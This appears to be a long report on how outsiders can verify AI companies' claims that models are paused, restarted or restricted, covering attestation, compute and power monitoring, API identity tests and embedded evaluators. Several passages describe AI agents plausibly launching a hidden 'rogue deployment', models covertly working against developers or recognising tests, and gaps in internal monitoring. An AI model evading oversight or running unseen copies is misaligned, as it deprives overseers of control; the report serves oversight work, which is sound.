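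Showing that a running model has the committed weights takes more work. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a server whose software contains the expected fingerprints. When the server starts, it checks the downloaded weights against these fingerprints and loads the model only if they match. A reviewer also needs evidence that the server runs this software, which hardware attestation is meant to provide.

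Cryptographic proofs of inference could avoid that dependence on hardware. In *Sable* (2026), the model's output comes with a proof that anyone can check to confirm that the output came from the committed weights. A proof made with other weights fails at an early step that takes little computation. Gao, Liang and Guestrin had judged such methods too slow for large language models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), citing one that took 41 minutes per prediction for an image-recognition model. The field has advanced since then, but these proofs are still a research technique. They are also evidence only about the runs for which the company produces a proof.

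### Hardware attestation

In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains how this works on NVIDIA's accelerators. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip. The chip combines the secret with measurements of its firmware to create a signing key, then signs a report that identifies its firmware and driver. A reviewer checks the signature through a chain of certificates that leads back to NVIDIA.

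The accelerator's report doesn't identify the model. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* describes a separate attestation that covers the server's software, including the fingerprints of the weights. A developer could put its access rules in the same software. A reviewer could then confirm, without seeing the weights, that a particular server runs one version of Heron and accepts requests only from listed accounts.

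Attestation became more practical for large models in 2026. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) said that current confidential computing, the set of features this kind of attestation relies on, didn't support work across several accelerators. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that encrypts the links between accelerators and lets a remote party verify the whole system. That could be enough for a server running a copy of Heron, but a frontier training run is a much larger task because hundreds or thousands of accelerators would have to be attested together.

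These protections slow a model only slightly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small language model on one accelerator with and without them. Throughput fell by about 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a busy company would use it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports almost no slowdown for larger models.

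A bigger problem is that the reviewer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Baker and colleagues expected that determined attackers could break existing implementations. They do mention a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic. For status claims, the main weakness is that a report from one server provides no information about an unattested server beside it.

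### Accounting for accelerator-hours

Compute accounting tries to rule out undisclosed uses of hardware by adding up all the work it did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that issue a signed receipt for each job. An operator could combine a month's receipts to show that a set of chips did no AI work, and the devices could also verify that chips were idle or switched off.

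Suppose Heron's developer has a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, which supply 240,000 accelerator-hours a day. The company can explain all but 3% of this time, or 7,200 accelerator-hours. A copy of Heron needs 16 accelerators, or 384 accelerator-hours a day, so the unexplained time is enough to run 18 copies continuously. To rule out even one copy, the company would have to explain all but 0.16% of the time. Crashed jobs, repairs and tests could easily take up more than that on an ordinary day.

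The same gap is much less worrying if the claim is about pretraining. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the standard formula:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

If each accelerator can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that, 7,200 unexplained accelerator-hours a day yield about 10²² operations. Reaching 10²⁶, California's threshold for a frontier model, would take 26 years at that rate. A company that accounts for 97% of its accelerator time in every data centre has therefore given strong evidence that it isn't secretly pretraining a frontier model. The evidence that nobody is using one is weak, and the company could still have done some fine-tuning.

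Counting hours is better than counting operations for checking status claims. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that cloud providers could estimate operations from billed hours and a default utilization rate. If they assumed 40% and the real figure was 50%, the estimate would be 20% too low, an error much larger than the 3% gap in the example. The paper also proposes checking each customer's jobs against total billed hours. It adds that providers would probably have to share information, because a customer can use several of them.

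The "explained" 97% also needs checking, since a job labelled "Wren, customer support" might have run Heron. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use trusted computers to rerun some of the declared work and check whether the results match. This would require access to the weights and code under strict confidentiality.

China already does something similar on a national scale, in much less detail. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), operators report their computing capacity every quarter, random inspections cover at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial authorities inspect electricity and traffic meters. The resulting statistics measure how much capacity exists, not which model is using it, but the inspections suggest that checking many data centres regularly is administratively feasible. The signed receipts are much further off. Baker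 and colleagues warned in 2025 that people could probably get around technical checks on or beside the chips until research had advanced substantially.

### What a power meter can detect

A power meter that the company doesn't control could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the company's own records. But energy is a poor measure of how much computation took place. The energy per operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's speed and voltage, and the meter records only total energy.

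Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much undeclared work could fit within this uncertainty. If a company declares C operations that cost between r_low and r_high joules each, and the energy for cooling and idling is uncertain by ΔE, the energy reading allows for at most this many hidden operations:

((r_high − r_low) × C + ΔE) / r_hidden

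Here r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use. With 100 declared operations at 1.0 to 1.2 joules each, an uncertainty of 4 joules and an r_hidden of 0.8 joules, the limit is 30 hidden operations. The hidden work must also fit into the machine's spare time.

Measurements on NVIDIA's A100 accelerators showed that, in the worst case, a power meter alone could miss work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, which is more than the machine was supposed to be able to do in total. With the most additional checks, including rerunning the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059 times declared capacity. In the example data centre, that would still equal 14,160 accelerator-hours at full speed, almost twice the 7,200 hours that the company couldn't explain. These are cautious upper limits, and real hidden work might be easier to notice, but a power meter can't establish that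 nobody is using Heron.

Power meters can help detect training. The accelerators in a large training run alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, which makes their power use rise and fall in a regular cycle. Serving users produces no such cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the cycle even when its speed drifts. In five-minute observations, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs and gave false alarms in 1% of observations with no training. A day has 288 such periods, so checking each one separately would produce about three false alarms a day. Over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise in the study.

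These figures come entirely from simulated data, in which one job used 90% of the AI computing power. The detector also responds to other machinery with a similar cycle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that measuring a whole data centre's power would be ineffective if other power-hungry work shared the building, and suggests separate data centres for AI.

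Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU, the usual kind of AI accelerator. A monitor that had learned only from permitted activity, idling and inference, raised an alarm when the current looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work. This is impressive on a small scale, but at the same rate, 10,000 accelerators with their own sensors would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate that rate reliably.

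Even a trusted meter might not have shown that OpenAI was training again on 1 October, because the company had paused only its most capable models, and training others could have produced the same signal throughout. Meters are better suited to a pause that covers all large training in a building. They can't verify a ban on staff use of a model if the company is still allowed to run other models there, because inference counts as normal activity whichever model is running.

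Network records could help check claims about access. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, while the operator keeps the underlying data for later inspection. Engineers who used Heron from their desks would leave traces in that traffic, but a copy of Heron that reviewed code inside the same data centre might not.

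### Testing which model a public interface serves

Customers can test a model on sale without the developer's help. Gao and colleagues' method compares answers from an API with answers from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so even two honest copies give different answers. The test therefore asks whether answers from the two sources differ from each other more than answers from the same source do. It estimates

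D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E means an average, x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the API, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same word or word fragment. If the sources are identical, D is zero apart from chance variation.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically caught about three-quarters of real changes (a median power of 77.4%) at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the summer of 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A flag doesn't prove dishonesty, since a provider may have compressed the weights to save money or set up its software differently. The test was also worse at telling apart closely related models, such as two generations of Llama.

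Cai and colleagues found a more serious weakness about six months later. When only 20% of the answers came from a compressed version of the model, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than chance. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better at distinguishing compressed models from the originals. In October, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reported a test that detected substitution in 10% of requests after a few hundred queries, which cost cents. The test also met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 plain, honest services in the study. This looks like progress, although the difficulty depends on how similar the substitute is to the original.

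Detecting that a model has changed may be enough to date a change of status, even if the new model isn't identified. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes by tracking the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible first words. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier ones, but it needs these probabilities, which many companies don't reveal.

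Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by looking for prompts where two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the answer. Even a small change to the model's weights tends to break the tie. Suppose a monitor sends five prompts three times a day, and each prompt produces "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that one prompt gives the same answer all three times is 1 in 4. The chance that all five do so on the same day is about 1 in 1,000, so that result would be good evidence of a change.

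Researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which on 29 January had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Two others may have been connected with a second notice, and the researchers reported no public explanation for the remaining five. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per service per year, so journalists or regulators could easily afford to watch hundreds of services.

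Such monitoring has limits. In a larger survey of 131 services, the researchers found suitable prompts for 78%. They had deliberately chosen cheap services, so the figure may be different for flagship models. New hardware or new standing instructions can also trigger an alarm, even if the weights are unchanged. An outsider can use the test to date the change, but still needs the company's disclosure to learn the cause. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that undisclosed changes weaken the connection between a company's compliance documents and the model customers get.

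### Closed and withdrawn models

Many identity tests need a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which outsiders don't have for models such as GPT-6.2 or Fable 5. *DiFR* (2025) checks a model's output against known weights. A company could use this method on its own traffic, as could a reviewer with access to the weights, but customers of a closed model can't. *KBF* (2026) compares a service with the developer's official one without needing the weights, but this works only if someone queries the official service before it closes.

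Anyone who may later need to identify a model should collect its answers while it is still available. For Fable 5, that meant the three days between its release and its suspension in June 2026. Comparing those answers with answers from the model that returned on 1 July would have needed care, because the new safeguards could change some answers even if the weights were the same.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a scheme in which an independent auditor registers a set of models and prepares secret marks that appear in the short reasoning summaries shown to users. The auditor can later check public responses for the right mark without access to the company's systems. The developer has to agree to the scheme before anyone doubts its claims.

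A response from a reseller is poor evidence that a retired or restricted model is still running, because the reseller may be serving a different model under that name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from those of the official version. Passing such a test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

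Outsiders cannot run any of these tests on a model that only staff use, because it has no public interface to query. A reviewer would need access inside the company and permission to publish the result.

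## Company pledges and outside reviewers

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as their own employees. Both were much vaguer about what the evaluators could publish, and the agreements OpenAI has made since then give the company a large say over what evaluators publish.

### What the safety policies promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company matches its safeguards to its models' capabilities. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the day wide internal use of Mythos Preview began. Anthropic had previously committed to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, it would no longer do so if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The policy now relies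 on published safety plans and periodic risk reports.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still opposes a general pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Amodei considers one "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz found no explanation of how the company would recognise that point. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The word "may" leaves the decision with Anthropic, and neither statement obliges the company to tell the public.

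The risk reports are the most useful part of the policy for tracking a model's status. Without the August report, outsiders would not have known about Model 2. But Anthropic had already halted its external cyber evaluations when the report came out, and it disclosed the halt only later. Amodei acknowledged the general problem in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as saying "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

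Anthropic has a second document, a "frontier compliance framework" that it wrote for California's SB 53. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft bill, called this framework weaker than the RSP and said it had no binding provisions on internal deployment. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it. If the stricter promises are only in the RSP, California probably couldn't fine Anthropic just for breaking them, so readers should check which document contains a given promise. Calvin's description may be too harsh, since the law requires the framework to address internal use.

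OpenAI's equivalent of the RSP is its Preparedness Framework. In an April 2025 revision, OpenAI left open the possibility of releasing a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one, according to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, which summarises an article in Fortune. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that the revised framework no longer required the company to test fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuned versions can keep running after a company pauses the original model. OpenAI began another rewrite in August 2026, so either point may have changed.

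The framework doesn't appear to set a deadline for telling the public about a pause or a restart. OpenAI's prompt disclosure of the Astra pause and its late disclosure of the October restart both seem compatible with it.

By September, OpenAI was also using safety cases. A safety case suits status disclosure because it lists the conditions under which a model may run. If one of those conditions fails, the company has a reason to stop and a date to record. But outsiders learned of the assumption behind OpenAI's September safety case only after that assumption had failed.

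The new safety requirements that OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned to Mills in November came without details or a start date.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

On 12 September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it.

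Restarting a model before meeting the published condition would break a safety commitment, so it would fall within the evaluators' role. The summary doesn't specify who they would report it to. The proposal also doesn't require the company itself to announce pauses or publish a list of who can use its models.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the best case for having evaluators inside the company. Outside testers usually received a model shortly before its release, when its weights were final. Such a test couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also doesn't cover internal use or the company's own procedures, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but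 the argument is sound. It applies even more strongly to pauses, because an evaluator who tests a model only once, before its release, can't see a training run stop in August and start again in September.

The White House accord of 29 September is weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but the government can't enforce it. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's promise as partnering with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A signatory could therefore choose an auditor who visits once a year over an evaluator with continuing access. Nothing in these descriptions would require a company to announce a pause,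 a restart or an access list.

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if a company misleads people about how safe its products are. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public and knowingly developed models without the necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development ‘Limits’*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". It isn't clear how much the case depends on OpenAI's pledges.

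### Pachocki's figures and proposed limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay "Perplexity and Intelligence". It disclosed how far the company's pretraining had progressed, which developers normally keep secret. He also proposed that developers agree on limits that none would cross until they could monitor their models better.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a test document one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives each possible next token a probability. If p(i) is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

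log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(N)]

A perfect predictor would score 0, so lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists the main figures. The right-hand column converts them into the typical probability the model gives to the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
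|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Unnamed model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The improvements look small, but Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. He doesn't know which capabilities would appear at 0.68 to 0.70. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that this range is an extrapolation and that he did not propose it as the limit.

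OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and the milestones developers must reach before exceeding it, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start, The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman endorsed Pachocki's essay, but The Vanguard USA found no sign in the essay or in TechCrunch's coverage that another developer had agreed to the proposal.

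A limit of this kind would work as a pause with a published condition for ending it. An embedded evaluator could run a new model on an agreed set of documents and check the score. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the measurement, because the test documents come from the company's internal code. Scores also can't be compared between companies that use different documents.

The larger difficulty, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that a model's abilities can improve while its perplexity stays the same. Longer reasoning has this effect, and training after pretraining can too. OpenAI's stops in July and August mostly concerned reinforcement learning, so a limit on perplexity alone would not have covered them. Such a limit also wouldn't restrict how staff use an existing model.

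The figures contain little information about the status of particular models. The model at 0.76 is listed without a name or date, though it may be the one behind the mathematics manuscripts of October. Publishing the figures is still a welcome precedent. Pachocki wrote that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" and that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this concern. Competitors would learn much less from the date on which a paused model restarted.

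### What the promises require

| Promise | Duty to announce a pause or restart | Duty to publish who has access | Carried out by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP 3.0 | None apparent | None apparent | Risk reports, including those of February and August |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | None apparent | None apparent | Used for the Astra pause; OpenAI has been rewriting it since August |
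| OpenAI's November requirements | Unknown | Unknown | In force, according to a spokesperson |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | None for the company; evaluators would report incidents | None apparent | Partly: METR has access at Anthropic, and four groups have limited agreements with OpenAI |
| White House accord | None apparent | None apparent | OpenAI counts its agreements with the four groups towards it |
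| Pachocki's proposal | None, although a limit would imply a pause | None | Figures published; no limit agreed |

### METR's review of four companies

The *Frontier Risk Report* is the broadest outside review so far. METR tested the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the report, in an assessment that ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. It could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers.

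METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version, according to METR's thread about the project. METR added a statement that the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

The main finding of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without people knowing. If that happened, a company could announce in good faith that a model was off while a copy of it was running. METR judged such a deployment plausible, which is a much weaker claim than having found one.

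The review covers only the assessment period. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use eight days after the assessment began, so its most capable model may have changed during the review. METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment ended, so readers couldn't use it to find out which models were running in the week of publication.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

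METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Featured Research* lists a review, published on 8 May, of the part of the February 2026 report that covers risks from automated AI research. For an earlier report on sabotage, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered its questions in writing and in conversation, as Charnock and colleagues describe. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methodology of one risk report but affirmed that the risk was low.

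This type of review tests whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions, but the reviewer depends on documents the company provides and usually can't establish that they are complete. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* is a similar review of OpenAI's analysis of a case in which it had accidentally scored models' written reasoning during training. The reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis and argued that companies should routinely let outsiders judge whether the companies have enough evidence for their claims about risk.

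In a more direct test, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking some, but not all, of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR published the results on 26 March.

On 5 November, METR published a more sensitive report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. For the report, which took months, Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models and estimates of how fast its models were improving, and let METR interview researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives its range as about 1.3 to 3 times. If development has doubled in speed, a company's models now change as much in a three-month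 reporting period as they used to in six.

The public can't fully check this conclusion. METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its view of the risks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted the criticism and wrote, "We redacted a lot". He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help rivals go faster and increase the danger that worried METR. That is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods, but it wouldn't justify hiding which models are in use.

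### Two reviews of OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate its agents' behaviour on site. They spent six days there and concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. METR published the findings on 26 August and said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions METR noted.

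In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, whose computers never left the building, The Straits Times reports. The pilot found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring and security, as Rein's exercise did at Anthropic.

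The reviewers also estimated that the monitoring could cover between 75% and 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic for models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If OpenAI had relied on this system to confirm that nobody was using a paused model, it could have missed up to a quarter of the activity. OpenAI may have had access logs better suited to that purpose, and it was expanding the monitoring at the time.

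OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a short summary on 22 October, 72 days after the pilot ended. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, citing CNBC, reports that the reviewers said they had not designed the pilot to provide full public transparency. OpenAI reported fixes, but the reviewers had not confirmed them.

Access for outside researchers can do little on its own to inform the public, as the dates of this pilot show. OpenAI's two-week stop in reinforcement learning overlapped with the pilot, and the Astra pause began four days before the pilot ended, so two outside researchers were working inside the company during both. OpenAI told the public about the two-week stop a week after they had left. The researchers' task was to study the monitoring, and they may not have known about the stop.

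| Review | Duration | Access | Control over publication | Left unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, four companies | 16 February to 16 March; published 19 May | Best internal models, raw reasoning, private information | Companies approved non-public evidence | Changes after 16 March |
| METR, Anthropic's monitoring | Three weeks; published 26 March | Selected monitoring and security systems | Unclear | Systems outside the selection |
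| METR, Anthropic's February risk report | Published 8 May | Anthropic's report; other access unclear | Unclear | Parts of the report outside automated research |
| METR, Anthropic's research speed | Several months; published 5 November | Scores of unreleased models, progress estimates, interviews | Anthropic redacted key findings | Causes of the speedup, for outside readers |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face attack | Six days on site; published 26 August | OpenAI's records of its agents | OpenAI could redact | Most events outside 7 to 13 July |
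| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring | 21 July to 11 August; published 22 October | Code, documents and some staff | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact | OpenAI's fixes |

### Embedded evaluators since October

On 15 October, 33 days after its pledge, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic did not count METR's November report as part of this programme, because work on the report had begun long before.

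OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro describes their tasks:

- Apollo will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish what it discovers.
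- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to measure alignment after training.

METR's task could be the most useful for status disclosure, because an evaluator who follows the largest run would know if it stopped.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its agreement in unusual detail. Its staff have six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that is internal only. They can read raw reasoning, many records of past training and test runs, and safety case documents. They can request more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The announcement says this access isn't comparable to an employee's.

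NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called OpenAI's programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to the copy of the article on HeadTopics (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

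This restriction matters for pauses because an engineer who knows that a "paused" model is still running may not want a manager to hear about a conversation with an assessor. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and can request company statements about things they learn informally. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

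In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the four groups are good choices and the work is valuable, but that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning the September pledge. He has also written that the companies generally don't give full employee-like access because they want to protect their intellectual property. His judgement of OpenAI seems right for now, although a six-week pilot may be a sensible way to begin.

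### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have mostly tested models and safeguards. Less is publicly known about their access to company records. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers. Government testers found weaknesses in the classifiers, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards.

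This access may be better than METR's for testing whether dangerous prompts get past a classifier. It gives much less information about whether staff are using a shelved model, because a tester can study a copy of the classifier without seeing the company's servers or access lists.

Government institutes don't depend on the companies for money, but they are part of governments that have their own interests. In the dispute over Fable 5, the public heard CAISI's opinion of the safeguards from Anthropic, which had built them. A short statement from CAISI itself would have been better evidence.

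### Who pays, who chooses and who redacts

The nonprofit reviewers have avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, being paid by the companies they review. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company.

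Reviewers still depend on the companies for future access, which may be harder to replace than money. A group that publishes an embarrassing report might not be invited back. METR's November report described accelerating development at Anthropic while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is some evidence that this risk hasn't silenced METR. But outsiders can't see the criticisms that a reviewer decided to leave out.

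Companies have more control over the scope of a review. OpenAI screens each Transluce staff member for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems before approving them, and it decides which models and records they see. Some of this control is unavoidable when reviewers can read valuable code. Transluce plans to publish OpenAI's refusals, which is a good remedy because readers can then see when the scope is narrow. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, presumably to keep evaluators from taking secrets to a rival.

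All the companies involved can influence what the public reads. The important difference is whether the reviewer may say that a redaction mattered, because readers who know that something important is missing can give the report less weight. METR could say so in its four-company report and in its November report on Anthropic, and it did so in the November report. In the OpenAI monitoring pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, though they expect more transparency in future. Transluce can report that OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions.

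### Could a reviewer announce that a pause had ended?

None of the published terms gives a reviewer an explicit right to announce that a pause has ended or that a company has broken its conditions. The closest precedent came in November, when Ajeya Cotra of METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its RSP. This was her own reading of the RSP and her colleagues' report, and Anthropic had promised to publish its own analysis of where it stood. But she could make the argument publicly because both documents were available, at least in part. When a company keeps using a shelved model, there is usually no public document to cite.

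Suppose Transluce's terms had been in force at OpenAI on 1 October, when the company resumed training its most capable models without telling the public, and a Transluce researcher had noticed. OpenAI could have seen any report before publication and asked for non-public information to be removed, which would have included the restart until 23 October. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, so it expects everything it publishes to be about released ones. That restriction would rule out a report on GPT-6.1 Astra, the shelved model that outsiders know least about.

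Transluce could complain to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. These are safeguards against a dangerous restart, because the committee could question the decision before it was too late to change. But customers, regulators and competitors wouldn't have learned anything sooner as a result.

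One more clause would fix most of this by letting a named reviewer state publicly, at any time, whether the company's latest announcement about a model's status is still accurate. On 1 October the reviewer could have said that the announcement was no longer accurate, without revealing anything about OpenAI's methods or the flaw in Brotli. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 and haven't settled its details, so they could still include such a clause.
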